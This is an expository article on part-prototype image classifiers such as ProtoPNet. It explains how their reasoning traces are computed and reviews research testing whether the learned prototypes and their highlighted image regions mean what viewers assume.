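# Checking whether an image classifier's learned prototypes have a consistent meaning

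## How a part-prototype classifier reaches a decision

A part-prototype network is an image classifier that scores classes by comparing regions of an image with learned prototypes. Each prototype is a list of numbers meant to represent one visual part or feature, such as the head of a particular woodpecker or the headlight of a particular car. Along with its label, the network can output which prototypes matched, where they matched and how many points each match added to the winning class's score. The designers of these models offer that output as the explanation of the prediction.

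Part-prototype classifiers come from research on interpretability, which tries to make the workings of machine-learning models open to inspection. Many explanation methods for image classifiers are post hoc, meaning that they fit an explanation to a finished network. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposed building the explanation into the classifier instead. Its design, the prototypical part network or ProtoPNet, appeared in revised form at the NeurIPS conference in 2019 and became the template for later models. Its main attraction was that the comparisons shown to a viewer are the same ones that produce the class scores. This does not guarantee that the comparisons mean what the viewer thinks they mean, and judging whether they do requires some knowledge of the computation.

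### From picture to class scores

ProtoPNet has three components: a backbone that turns an image into a grid of numbers, a prototype layer that compares the grid with the prototypes, and a final layer that adds up the results. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) still defines prototypical-part networks by these components.

The backbone is an ordinary image-recognition network without its last layers. Chen and colleagues took several standard VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks that had already learned general visual features from the ImageNet photograph collection, and added two small layers on top. The resulting network turns a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position. These 49 vectors are the latent patches of the image ("latent" because they belong to the network's internal feature space, not to the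 pixels). The grid keeps the layout of the picture, so the upper-left latent patch belongs to the upper left of the photograph, and each position nominally corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels.

A prototype is a vector of the same length as a latent patch, so the distance between them can be measured. Each class has its own ten prototypes. In *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) point out that a task with 200 bird species therefore has 2,000 prototypes, each adding a comparison to follow for a single image.

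For one prototype and one latent patch, the prototype layer subtracts the two vectors number by number, squares the differences and adds them. The sum is the squared distance d². A formula then turns small distances into large similarities:

similarity = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

The logarithm is the natural one, and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero when the two vectors coincide. With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.02 gives a similarity of about 3.93, and a squared distance of 0.3 gives about 1.47. An exact match gives 9.21, the highest possible value, while at a squared distance of 1 the similarity is down to 0.69. The curve is steep near zero and flat further out: going from 0.02 to 0.01 adds about 0.68, but going from 0.3 to 0.29 adds less than 0.03. (The 2018 version of the paper has log(1 + 1/(d² + ε)) instead. The form above is the one in *This Looks Like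 That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), and the two give practically the same numbers.)

Comparing one prototype with all 49 latent patches yields a 7 by 7 grid of similarities, the activation map. The network keeps only the largest value, a step called max pooling, and uses it as the prototype's similarity score for the image. In Chen and colleagues' example of a clay-coloured sparrow, a prototype for that species' head scored 3.954 and one for a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447, close to the two values worked out above. Max pooling also discards the location, so a score of 3.93 counts the same in the next step whether it came from the bird's head, its feet or a twig.

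The final layer holds one weight for every pair of prototype and class. To score a class, it multiplies each similarity score by the weight for that class and adds up the products, and the class with the highest total wins. Chen and colleagues printed part of the sum for a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, next to the corresponding part for the red-cockaded woodpecker:

| Class | Similarity score | Weight | Points |
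|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied woodpecker | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied woodpecker | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied woodpecker | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| Red-cockaded woodpecker | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded woodpecker | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded woodpecker | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |

The 6.499 points come from a match at the bird's head, and the 4.392 from a match at its wing. The full totals were 32.736 points for the red-bellied woodpecker and 16.886 for the red-cockaded, a margin of 15.850. A reasoning trace is a list like this one, with prototypes, matched regions, similarity scores, weights and class totals. The trace in the figure is incomplete. Its three rows for the winning class add up to 16.929, so nearly half of that class's total came from rows the figure omits.

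The activation map determines which image regions a trace shows. To show what a prototype looks like, Chen and colleagues enlarged the 7 by 7 map to the size of the training photograph the prototype came from, then cropped the photograph to the smallest rectangle enclosing the top 5 percent of the map's values. A box on the test photograph marks the region where the same prototype activated most strongly.

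### Three stages of training

The prototypes begin as random vectors, and training turns them into something usable in three stages.

In the opening stage the backbone and the prototypes change together. An optimiser makes many small adjustments, each intended to lower a penalty, the loss, on the training images. The final layer stays frozen meanwhile, with a weight of 1 between each prototype and its own class and −0.5 between the prototype and every other class. The loss has the form

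loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ · cluster + λ₂ · separation

where λ₁ and λ₂ are constants that set how much the last two terms count. Cross-entropy is the usual classification penalty, which is large when the correct class gets a low probability. The other terms concern distances. For a training image x of class y:

cluster(x) = the smallest ‖z − p‖² over all latent patches z of x and all prototypes p of class y

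separation(x) = −(the smallest ‖z − p‖² over all latent patches z of x and all prototypes p of other classes)

The loss averages the cluster and separation terms over the training set. Lowering the cluster term pulls a latent patch of the image towards a prototype of its class. Lowering the separation term pushes the image's latent patches away from the prototypes of all other classes, including look-alike species. If the smallest squared distance between a patch and a prototype is 0.02 for the right class and 0.3 for all other classes, the image contributes 0.02 to the cluster term and −0.3 to the separation term.

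Because the cluster term uses only the smallest distance, one good match between any of the ten prototypes and any of the 49 latent patches is enough to lower it, and the matching pair can differ from image to image. Cross-entropy rewards high scores on all ten prototypes, but because of max pooling, those scores can come from anywhere in the image. A prototype could therefore match the wing in one photograph and the tail in the next without increasing the loss.

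After the first training stage, a prototype is a point in feature space with no picture attached. Projection then replaces it with the nearest latent patch from a training image of its class, which links the prototype to a specific place in a specific photograph. This link is the basis for claiming that a prototype is a real example. Because projection moves the prototypes, it can also change predictions. Chen and colleagues proved that, under conditions on how far the prototypes move, projection lowers the correct class's score by at most some amount Δ and raises any other score by at most Δ. A correct prediction therefore stays correct if the two highest class scores were at least 2Δ apart before projection. The guarantee does not cover images with a smaller gap.

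The last stage refits only the final layer. The loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that connect prototypes to classes other than their own, which drives those weights from −0.5 towards zero. Chen and colleagues wanted the model to rely less on elimination, meaning assigning a bird to one species because it doesn't resemble another. The weights between prototypes and their own classes also change, which is why the table above shows 1.180 instead of the starting value of 1. ProtoPNet projects its prototypes during training, replacing them every tenth pass through the training data, according to Nauta and colleagues.

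On cropped bird photographs, the resulting classifiers were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same backbones without a prototype layer. With the VGG-16 backbone, ProtoPNet was slightly more accurate, at 76.1 percent against 74.6 percent. These figures measure only how often the label is right, so a network could reach them even if each prototype matched a different thing in every picture.

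### Class labels and bird parts

ProtoPNet learns from class labels alone. Chen and colleagues used bounding boxes to crop the bird photographs, but they gave the model no labels for parts such as the beak or wing. Training therefore doesn't require a prototype to match a part. The designers hoped that prototypes would match parts, but this has to be checked after training.

*PIP Net* (2023) gives an example using clip-art scenes of two children. One class contains every scene with a sun or a dog, and the other contains the rest. A network can sort these scenes correctly with a single prototype that covers both sun and dog, because scenes with either one have the same class label, whereas a viewer would expect a separate prototype for each.

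Checking for parts requires images in which someone has marked them, so much of the research uses CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs. In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues describe 11,788 images of 200 species from the photo site Flickr. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 5,994 of them for training and 5,794 for testing. For each image, five paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk clicked on 15 body parts and recorded whether each part was visible, and the dataset gives the median of their clicks. Because each part label is a point rather than an outline, any test that uses it needs a rule for how near a region must be to count as a match. Each image also has a bounding box and 312 yes-or-no attributes, most of which describe the colour, pattern or shape of a particular part.

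Wah and colleagues warn that some pairs of bird species in the dataset, such as some sparrows, are nearly indistinguishable even for expert birdwatchers. This makes the dataset useful for studying confusion between classes. However, Caltech warns on the dataset's page that its images overlap with ImageNet, so a backbone trained on ImageNet may already have been trained on some of the test photographs.

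### Later designs

Most later models still compare images with prototypes but change how the comparison works. In ProtoTree, Nauta and colleagues placed about 200 prototypes at the branching points of a decision tree, where the presence or absence of each one routes the image towards a set of class probabilities. TesNet (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space*) replaces the squared distance with an inner product, pushes the prototypes of a class towards right angles with one another and moves the classes further apart. ProtoPool (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021, *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*) lets classes share prototypes from a common pool and scores a prototype by how far its best match exceeds its average match across the image. ProtoViT (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues,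 2024, *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*) uses a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small squares, as its backbone. It builds each prototype from several sub-parts that can match neighbouring squares in flexible arrangements.

ProtoPNet, the original design, is notoriously sensitive to its training settings. Moffett, Willard and colleagues, in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, found that measuring the angle between vectors instead of their distance made it much more robust. Because designs measure similarity differently, their raw scores are not comparable. A cosine never exceeds 1, for example, while the original ProtoPNet's scores can pass 9.

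### Three separate questions

A reader may draw three conclusions from the first row for the red-bellied woodpecker, any one of which can be false while the other two are true: the prototype stands for a head, the network found the head inside the box, and this is part of why the bird got its label.

A person chose the label "head" after looking at one source image and one match, so the prototype may not have one consistent meaning. If it also matches heads in other photographs, it has part consistency, which researchers can score as the degree to which a prototype matches the same annotated part in different images. Even then, it might be responding to a colour or texture that heads happen to have.

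The box displayed for a prototype may not show the region that the network used, even if the prototype's meaning is perfectly stable. The box comes from stretching a 7 by 7 grid over the photograph, on the assumption that each latent patch describes the pixels beneath it. But a latent patch can depend on pixels far outside its own square, and Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) argue in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that in existing models it depends on the entire image.

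The trace accounts for the prediction arithmetically if it lists every row, because the class score is the sum of the points. But a prediction is a choice between classes, so a row that adds eight points to the winning class explains little if a similar row adds eight points to the runner-up. Correct arithmetic also does not show that the rows are labelled correctly. The 7.669 points in the woodpecker's first row would be the same whether the prototype stood for the head, the colour red or the bark behind the bird.

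## What the nearest patches show about a prototype

People usually work out what a prototype stands for by looking at its nearest-patch gallery, a row of the image crops that match it most strongly. If all the crops contain an albatross's head, the viewer concludes that the prototype means "albatross head". But the gallery depends on which images are searched and how many crops are shown, so different galleries for the same prototype can support different conclusions.

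### Building a gallery

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a set of images, such as the training photographs of CUB-200-2011, and run each one through the trained network.
2. For each image, record the prototype's similarity score.
3. Sort the images by similarity score and keep the highest few.
4. Crop each image kept to the smallest rectangle around the top 5 percent of its enlarged activation map (the 95th percentile and above), the same rule that produces the prototype's own picture.

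A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so the top 5 percent is about 2,500, the area of a square 50 pixels wide. If the highest values lie in two separate places, the rectangle covers both and everything between them. Because the threshold is relative to each image's own map, step 4 produces a crop even when the prototype matched nothing well. That crop looks as definite as one from a good match, so a gallery needs the similarity score beside each picture. The crop can also miss the pixels that determined the score, even when the images are chosen correctly.

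Looking at the results takes much longer than computing the scores. With 2,000 prototypes and ten crops for each, a complete set of galleries has 20,000 pictures. Papers therefore print galleries for only a handful of prototypes.

### What Chen and colleagues found in 2019

A table of all the similarity scores would have a row for each prototype and a column for each image. Sorting a row gives the images nearest to that prototype, which form its gallery, and sorting a column gives the prototypes nearest to that image. Chen and colleagues printed examples of both in the 2019 version of their paper.

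The nearest-prototype analysis covered two photographs, one of a Florida jay and one of a cardinal, and the three prototypes that matched each most strongly. The jay's three were all wing prototypes from its own species, and they matched its wing. The cardinal's three were head prototypes, and they matched its head. The comparisons made sense in these two photographs, but a prototype that matched the jay's wing could still match a tail or a branch in another picture.

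The nearest images are the better test of consistent meaning because the prototype stays fixed while the photograph varies. Chen and colleagues showed the nearest training and test images for three prototypes. The matching patches were all heads of black-footed albatrosses for the first, yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers for the second, and the feet of a gull for the third. They wrote that a prototype's nearest patches generally share one concept and mostly come from its own class, and that the exceptions are usually background patches, which they could prune.

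The paper supports "generally" with these selected figures and gives no count of how many prototypes passed. Chen and colleagues said they were not trying to measure interpretability, because the existing collection of labelled visual concepts covered scenes and everyday objects and might lack the fine details that a bird classifier learns. Still, three examples are weak support for a claim about 2,000 prototypes. If only half of a network's prototypes were consistent, three drawn at random would all be consistent one time in eight, and nothing in the paper suggests that these three were drawn at random. Sixty consistent prototypes out of sixty random draws would be much stronger evidence, since that result would have less than a 5 percent chance if fewer than about 95 percent of the prototypes were consistent. By 2023, *PIP Net* was making nearly the opposite claim about existing models,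 that one prototype can refer to different real-world concepts.

### Which patches end up in view

Some of this disagreement could come from how people build galleries, most simply from how many crops they include. CUB-200-2011 has about 30 training photographs per species, so a gallery of five crops covers at most a sixth of the prototype's own class, while a gallery of fifty must include at least twenty photographs of other species. The same prototype can therefore look consistent in the short gallery and mixed in the long one.

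A prototype tends to look better on training images than on test images, partly because training pulled patches of the training images towards the prototypes. The first crop in a training gallery may not count as evidence at all. After projection, a prototype is identical to a latent patch from one training photograph, so that photograph automatically gets the highest possible score and comes first. A training gallery is still useful for seeing what the prototype was fitted to, but a claim about new photographs needs a gallery of images that weren't used in training, such as test images.

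Restricting the gallery to the prototype's own class makes agreement even easier, because birds of one species share most of their features. If every bird of a species has red webbed feet, photographs of that species can't show whether the prototype responds to the redness or the webbing. Photographs of other species can, if the birds have one feature without the other. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* includes a prototype that a person would probably read as a webbed foot, but its highest-scoring test images from other classes suggested that it responds to red feet. Another prototype appeared to show a red eye, but its best matches in other classes had dark and light stripes around the eye, and the eye's colour mattered little. In a gallery of the prototype's own species, the wrong label would have fitted both prototypes as well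 as the right one.

For predictions, the most important choice is whether to show only the strongest matches or a sample from the whole range of scores. Strong matches have to resemble each other, at least in the network's feature space, because two latent patches within a distance r of the prototype can be at most 2r apart. In the original ProtoPNet, two patches that each score 3.93 against a prototype (a squared distance of 0.02) can have a squared distance of at most 0.08 between them, so they would score at least 2.60 against each other. If two patches each score 1.47, the squared distance between them can reach 1.2, which gives a score of only 0.61. They may lie on opposite sides of the prototype and have little in common. So a row of matching crops at the top of the ranking is partly a consequence of geometry, and it doesn't show that the weaker matches agree.

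Weaker matches still count towards the class totals. In Chen and colleagues' woodpecker example, three weak matches gave the wrong species almost 7 points. A gallery of those prototypes' best matches would probably not include the woodpecker photograph. To examine such cases, one can divide the images into bands by similarity score and draw a few at random from each. If the crops show heads in the top band and a mixture of heads, wings and leaves further down, "head" fairly describes the prototype only when it scores highly.

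### Colour, shape or texture

Even a well-chosen gallery can leave a prototype's meaning unclear, because an image patch has many properties at once. In one example from the 2020 paper, the prototype's picture is a patch from a white pelican. The prototype could be responding to the white neck, the orange of the beak or the beak's shape. In another, the picture is a green, dotted patch from a spotted catbird. The network gave it a high similarity to a patch of a different colour from another species, although a person might expect it to match other green things.

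More crops help if they differ in ways that separate the prototype's possible meanings. A gallery with dotted feathers in several colours would suggest that the pattern matters and the colour doesn't. But if every dotted bird in the dataset is green, no number of crops will show whether the pattern matters, the colour matters, or both do, and someone has to alter the pictures to find out.

### Changing one property at a time

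The 2020 paper does this with a test that alters one visual property of an image and measures how much the similarity score changes. If shifting a bird from blue to purple barely lowers the score, colour contributed little to the match. The test covers five properties:

| Property | How the test alters the image |
|---|---|
| Hue | Shifts the colour of every pixel |
| Saturation | Averages the image with its greyscale version |
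| Contrast | Averages every pixel with the image's mean grey value |
| Shape | Displaces pixels along a sine wave, horizontally and vertically |
| Texture | Applies a noise-removal filter that blurs fine patterns but keeps outlines |

To make the scores comparable, the researchers adjusted the strengths of the five alterations until each moved the training images by the same average distance, 0.0002, in the network's feature space. They kept the changes small because a heavily distorted image is unlike anything in the training set, and the network might respond to it erratically.

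The importance of a property for one image is then

local importance = g − ĝ

where g is the prototype's similarity score on the original image and ĝ is its score on the altered one. Both scores come from the same position in the grid. Without this condition, the prototype's best match could jump to another part of the altered bird, and the subtraction would compare two different parts.

To describe a prototype in general, the test combines the local values from all training images. A plain average would be misleading, because many photographs don't contain the feature at all. If a prototype represents a certain beak and the photograph has no such beak, changing the colours makes almost no difference, and the near-zero result would suggest that colour is unimportant. The test therefore weights each image by its original similarity score:

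global importance = Σ(local importance × g) / Σ g

Suppose a hue change lowers a prototype's score by 1.5 on an image where it was originally 6, and by 0.02 on an image where it was originally 0.5. The plain average of the two drops is 0.76. The average weighted by the original scores is about 1.39, much closer to the drop on the image that contains the feature.

The researchers applied the test to a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes and 78.3 percent accuracy on the bird test set. Saturation and contrast had modest effects on all the prototypes. The effects of hue, shape and texture varied far more between prototypes, especially those of hue, so some prototypes depended heavily on colour and others hardly at all. The catbird patch matched because of its texture, contrast and shape, and hue was unimportant. The prototype that looked like a webbed foot depended mainly on hue, which fits the red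 feet among its matches from other species.

Prototypes that look alike can depend on different image properties. Of four white-pelican prototypes that a person would find very similar, one depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture. Among the 9,000 possible pairs of prototypes from the same class, 63 were identical and another 93 were very close in feature space. Most of the close pairs, however, had similar importance scores on all five properties, so the second prototype probably added little.

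For one prototype, shape was the most important property overall, but some test images matched it strongly because of hue, texture or contrast. A single word, such as "beak", could describe every crop in the prototype's gallery even if the crops matched for different reasons, and the gallery can't show those reasons.

The test's designers acknowledge that its alterations overlap, since blurring texture can also change shape slightly. They had no ground truth to compare the results with, so they judged individual explanations by whether these looked reasonable and agreed with the nearest test images. The alterations also apply to the whole photograph, so a drop in similarity may come partly from changes to the background.

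The similarity curve is steep near zero distance, which adds another bias because the same disturbance in feature space looks much more important on a strong match than on a weak one. The global score also gives strong matches extra weight, so, like a gallery of top matches, it mostly describes the prototype's strongest matches.

### Prototypes with several pictures

*This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) points out another limit of the five importance scores, which can show that texture matters without showing which texture. To address this, the paper introduces ProtoConcepts, which makes each prototype a ball in feature space instead of a single point. Every training patch inside the ball serves as a picture of the prototype, and the viewer works out its meaning from what the pictures have in common.

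For this to be honest, the network has to treat all the patches in the ball as equally good matches. ProtoConcepts achieves this by putting a ceiling on the similarity:

similarity = the smaller of log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)) and log((r + 1)/(r + ε))

Here d² is the squared distance from the patch to the centre, and r is the radius, on the same scale as d². If r were 0.3, patches with squared distances of 0.02 and 0.25 would both score 1.47. Outside the ball, the score falls with distance from the centre, as in the original ProtoPNet. For models that compare angles instead of distances, the cosine has an equivalent ceiling.

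ProtoConcepts trains with two new penalties. The first adds up the distances for the k closest prototypes of the image's class, whereas the original cluster term counts only the closest one. With k = 10 and ten prototypes per class, this penalty pulls every prototype of the class toward a patch in every training image of that class. The second is the sum of the squared radii, which keeps the balls small. There is no projection step. After training, the method removes any ball that contains no training patches, since there is no picture to show for it, and refits the final layer.

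The size of the balls is a compromise. Ma and colleagues varied the starting radius in a model with 202 prototypes. At a radius of 4.0, only 61 balls contained any training patches, and removing the rest lowered accuracy from 85.4 to 81.5 percent. At 4.5, 188 balls contained patches and accuracy stayed at 85.2 percent. At 5.0, all 202 did, with 85.0 percent accuracy. Ma and colleagues warned that too large a ball would take in patches with different meanings, which these figures would not show. They offered this as reasoning and did not measure it, which is unfortunate because the same question arises about weaker matches in ordinary galleries.

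The results also depended on k. With k = 1, only about 50 prototypes in the same kind of model had pictures, and accuracy after pruning fell to 67.7 percent.

With suitable settings, the change reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. When Ma and colleagues added ProtoConcepts to ProtoPNet, TesNet and ProtoPool with several backbones, accuracy on the bird photographs ranged from 0.9 percentage points below the original model to 1.2 above it.

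Several of their examples show how extra pictures can correct a first impression. For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, the single ProtoPNet patch contained a red throat, which a viewer would naturally take as the feature. The pictures from the ball included throats with red or grey, which suggested that the prototype covered the grey head and the transition to the body. For a Forster's tern, the single patch left red feet as a possibility, but the ball pointed to a grey wing and white belly. Another ball, which matched a yellow-headed blackbird, contained mostly yellow heads and black bodies but also a bird with red and white stripes, an inconsistency that a single patch could not have shown. Ma and colleagues called this concept not cohesive and suggested that an analyst might decide not to trust it.

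They also tested whether the extra pictures helped people. For each of ten test photographs, participants saw the explanations for the model's two highest-scoring classes, without the scores, and had to choose which class the model had predicted. People with ordinary ProtoPNet explanations chose correctly 51.5 percent of the time on average, statistically no better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. People with ProtoConcepts explanations averaged 62.1 percent. The improvement is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003), but the test used only ten photographs, so it may not carry over to others.

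Showing the patches inside the ball as a gallery has a clear advantage, because the network sets the cut-off. Every patch in the ball gets the same similarity, so the viewer sees a group that the model treats as interchangeable. But patches outside the ball also add points, and the gallery leaves them out. The gallery also doesn't include a description of what the patches share. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, viewers still have to decide that themselves, and they may disagree.

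### Galleries in a 2026 wildlife classifier

Researchers still rely on galleries, for example with a recent classifier of mountain gazelles. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (Boneh Shitrit, Kedem and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifier, which tells males from females in pictures from camera traps, the automatic cameras that ecologists leave in the field. Its features come from DINOv3, a vision transformer kept unchanged during training. Each of the classifier's 96 prototypes is a set of 4 to 11 vectors, which are matched to different positions in the image. A vector with no good match can be left unmatched, so if the second horn is hidden, its vector doesn't have to match a bush instead.

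To explain a prototype, Boneh Shitrit and colleagues search the training set for the images that activate it most and mark the positions its vectors matched. They then rank the test images by activation and lay a heat map over the highest-ranked ones. The published galleries show 20 test images per prototype, with the activation value above each one. Readers need the values because each heat map is scaled to its own peak, so even a weak match would show a bright spot. The galleries also give the prototype's weight for each sex and the number of test images in which it contributed most to the decision.

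This check is stricter than the 2019 one in two ways. The 240 test images come from eight cameras that weren't used for training, so a prototype can't look consistent just because the same bush appears in both sets. Boneh Shitrit and colleagues also ranked the prototypes by how often each was the top contributor, which shows how much each one mattered. The recognisable groups were horns, the neck and upper chest, and the middle of the body, which field guides use to tell the sexes apart.

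They describe the prototypes as strongly consistent, but their evidence is again the pictures. They report no score such as purity, the share of a prototype's top patches that contain the same annotated part. Each gallery also shows only the 20 strongest matches, a twelfth of the test set. If a prototype was the top contributor in 60 images, its gallery would omit at least 40 of them.

Inspection showed that three of the prototypes matched the habitat rather than the animal, which accuracy figures would not have revealed. Male and female gazelles behave differently, so the habitat can help predict sex at one set of cameras but be misleading elsewhere. These three were the least influential of the prototypes shown. When Boneh Shitrit and colleagues removed them and briefly retrained the model, its macro-F1 score (an accuracy measure that counts both sexes equally) fell from 0.878 to 0.874.

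## Whether the highlighted patch is what the model used

The crops in a gallery are taken from the enlarged activation map, on the assumption that each latent patch describes only the pixels beneath it. When that assumption fails, the highlighted region does not match the pixels that determined the similarity score, a problem called spatial misalignment. This can make a prototype look more sensible than it is, or make a sensible prototype look faulty.

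### How far one latent patch reaches

The receptive field of a latent patch is the set of pixels that can influence it. Its size follows from the layers of the backbone. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small window of the layer below, often 3 by 3 positions. A pooling layer merges neighbouring positions, which typically halves the width of the grid. Let r be the width of the receptive field and j the spacing between neighbouring grid positions, both in pixels. A layer with a window of width k and a step of s changes them to

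r′ = r + (k − 1) · j

j′ = j · s

For VGG-16, one of the backbones in the original ProtoPNet experiments, r and j both start at 1. The first two convolutional layers widen the field to 3 and then 5 pixels, and the first pooling layer (k = 2, s = 2) widens it to 6 and doubles the spacing. Later pooling layers also double the spacing, so each convolutional layer after one adds twice as many pixels as those just before it. The field is 6, 16, 44, 100 and 212 pixels wide at the ends of the network's five blocks.

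The final spacing is 32 pixels, so the central cell of the 7 by 7 grid nominally corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2 percent of the 224 by 224 photograph. But the cell's value can depend on a receptive field of 212 by 212 pixels, almost 90 percent of the photograph. If the small square covers a bird's eye, changing the bird's tail or the branch under it can still change the cell's value. A corner cell's receptive field runs off the edge of the photograph, which leaves 122 by 122 pixels, about 30 percent.

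Carmichael and colleagues report that the receptive fields of this network's 49 cells cover an average of 52.5 percent of the photograph. For most of the part-prototype networks they surveyed, the backbone's average was 100 percent.

A receptive field is only an upper limit on the area that can affect an output. Pixels near its centre usually have more influence, because more paths through the layers connect them to the output. The small square could therefore account for most of the influence, but only experiments can show whether it does.

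Enlarging the map also relies on the grid having kept the photograph's layout. Carmichael and colleagues point out that a network could swap the rows and columns of its grid before comparing it with the prototypes. Because max pooling ignores location, the similarity scores and the prediction would stay the same, while a match at the upper right would appear at the lower left. Ordinary backbones don't do this, but the example shows that the model doesn't use the box to make its prediction. The smooth heat map also looks more detailed than it is, because its 50,176 values are interpolated from 49.

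### Tracing a score back to the pixels

Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, replaced the enlarged map with a method called Prototypical Relevance Propagation, or PRP. It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, an existing technique that divides a network's output among its inputs. For one prototype and one image, it works backwards:

1. It assigns the whole similarity score to the grid position with the best match and gives every other position zero.
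2. It divides that amount among the 128 numbers of the latent patch. Numbers that are close to the prototype's get larger shares, in proportion to 1 divided by the squared difference (plus a small constant).
3. It moves back through the backbone one layer at a time, dividing each unit's amount among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit with an amount of 6 received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, they get 4 and 2.

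In the convolutional layers, PRP counts only positive contributions. It gives every pixel a value, so its map can be much finer than a 7 by 7 grid. In horse photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, for example, the enlarged map for one prototype highlighted a lower corner with both grass and a photographer's watermark, while the PRP map picked out the watermark's text. Between 15 and 20 percent of the horse photographs have this watermark, so a network can use it to recognize horses.

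A plausible picture is weak evidence that the method works, so Gautam and colleagues also tested it with a clue they had planted. They trained ProtoPNets on five classes of American traffic signs after adding a yellow square, like a sticky note, to stop signs. The square appeared on every stop sign in one dataset and on half of them in a second. In a third, 15 percent of the stop signs had the square and were mislabeled "speed limit". After training, the researchers looked at the enlarged maps, removed the prototypes that seemed to have learned the square, and refitted the final layer. The table gives the percentage of stop signs that each network classified correctly.

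| Training stop signs | Test stop signs | Original network | Suspect prototypes removed | Final layer refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with square | With square | 100 | 21.6 | 88.8 |
| All with square | Without square | 6.5 | 38.2 | 38.2 |
| Half with square | With square | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Half with square | Without square | 94.6 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| 15% with square, mislabelled | With square | 1.0 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
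| 15% with square, mislabelled | Without square | 96.0 | 96.0 | 95.6 |

The first network had clearly learned the square, since it recognised only 6.5 percent of stop signs without it. None of its ten stop-sign prototypes had an enlarged map that clearly marked the square, though two of the maps seemed to cover part of it. Removing those two prototypes cut accuracy on signs with the square to 21.6 percent, but refitting the final layer brought it back to 88.8 percent. Accuracy on signs without the square was then 38.2 percent. The other eight prototypes must therefore also have carried information about the square, although their maps highlighted other areas.

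In the second network, removing the two suspected prototypes made almost no difference, probably because all ten prototypes responded to the square in the PRP maps, some more strongly than others. In the third, only one speed-limit prototype appeared to respond to the square in the enlarged maps, but the PRP maps showed that almost all of them did.

These results matter for the gazelle classifier, whose designers inspected its prototypes and removed three that represented habitat. Accuracy barely changed, which could mean that habitat mattered little or that other prototypes also contained information about it. We can't tell which from heat maps that show horns and necks, because the heat maps were misleading for the stop-sign prototypes that had learned the square.

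PRP leaves the classifier unchanged, so it doesn't reduce accuracy, but it also can't stop a prototype from responding to a sticky note, only reveal that it does. To fix this, Gautam and colleagues proposed removing the affected training images. They treated an image's ten PRP maps as ten views of it and used clustering algorithms to sort the images into two groups. They tested this on the half-marked dataset, the mislabelled one and another in which 20 percent of the stop signs had the square. One algorithm put between 94.5 and 99.6 percent of the images in the right group. This is encouraging, though the researchers knew in advance that there was one artefact to find and that two groups would be enough.

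### Deleting the pixels that a picture marks

Without a planted artefact, researchers can still test a heat map by covering the pixels it marks, which should sharply lower the similarity score if those pixels determined it. In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) used this test on ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They compared enlarged maps, PRP and SmoothGrads, with a random heat map as a baseline. SmoothGrads measures how the score responds to small changes in each pixel and averages the results over noisy copies of the image.

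For each picture, they blackened the highest-ranked pixels in steps of 0.1 percent of the image, up to 2 percent. After each step, they divided the similarity at the original grid position by its starting value. The average of these ratios is near 1 if the marked pixels are irrelevant and lower if they matter. They ran the test both on the training images that the prototypes came from and on test images. With a ResNet-50 backbone and bird photographs, the averages were as follows:

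| Model and images | Enlarged map | PRP | SmoothGrads | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, prototypes' own images | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| ProtoPNet, test images | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| ProtoTree, prototypes' own images | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| ProtoTree, test images | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

For ProtoTree, the enlarged map was hardly better than marking pixels at random. It did much better for ProtoPNet, but the comparison is uneven because ProtoPNet worked on photographs cropped to the bird, where even a misplaced patch is likely to land on the bird.

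Xu-Darme and colleagues also measured how often the displayed crop appeared to show background, with less than 5 percent of it overlapping the bird's outline. With enlarged maps, this was true of 35.4 percent of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9 percent of its matches in test images. With PRP, both figures fell to 0.5 percent. Someone looking at the enlarged maps would conclude that the model often compared branches and sky, when most of the influential pixels were on birds. Enlarged maps can therefore suggest a bias that is mostly absent, as well as hide a real one as they did in the stop-sign networks.

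Part of the drop to 0.5 percent may come from the shape of the crops. PRP marks individual pixels, and if these are scattered, the rectangle around them is large and more likely to include some of the bird. However, PRP also does better on the deletion scores, which don't depend on the rectangle.

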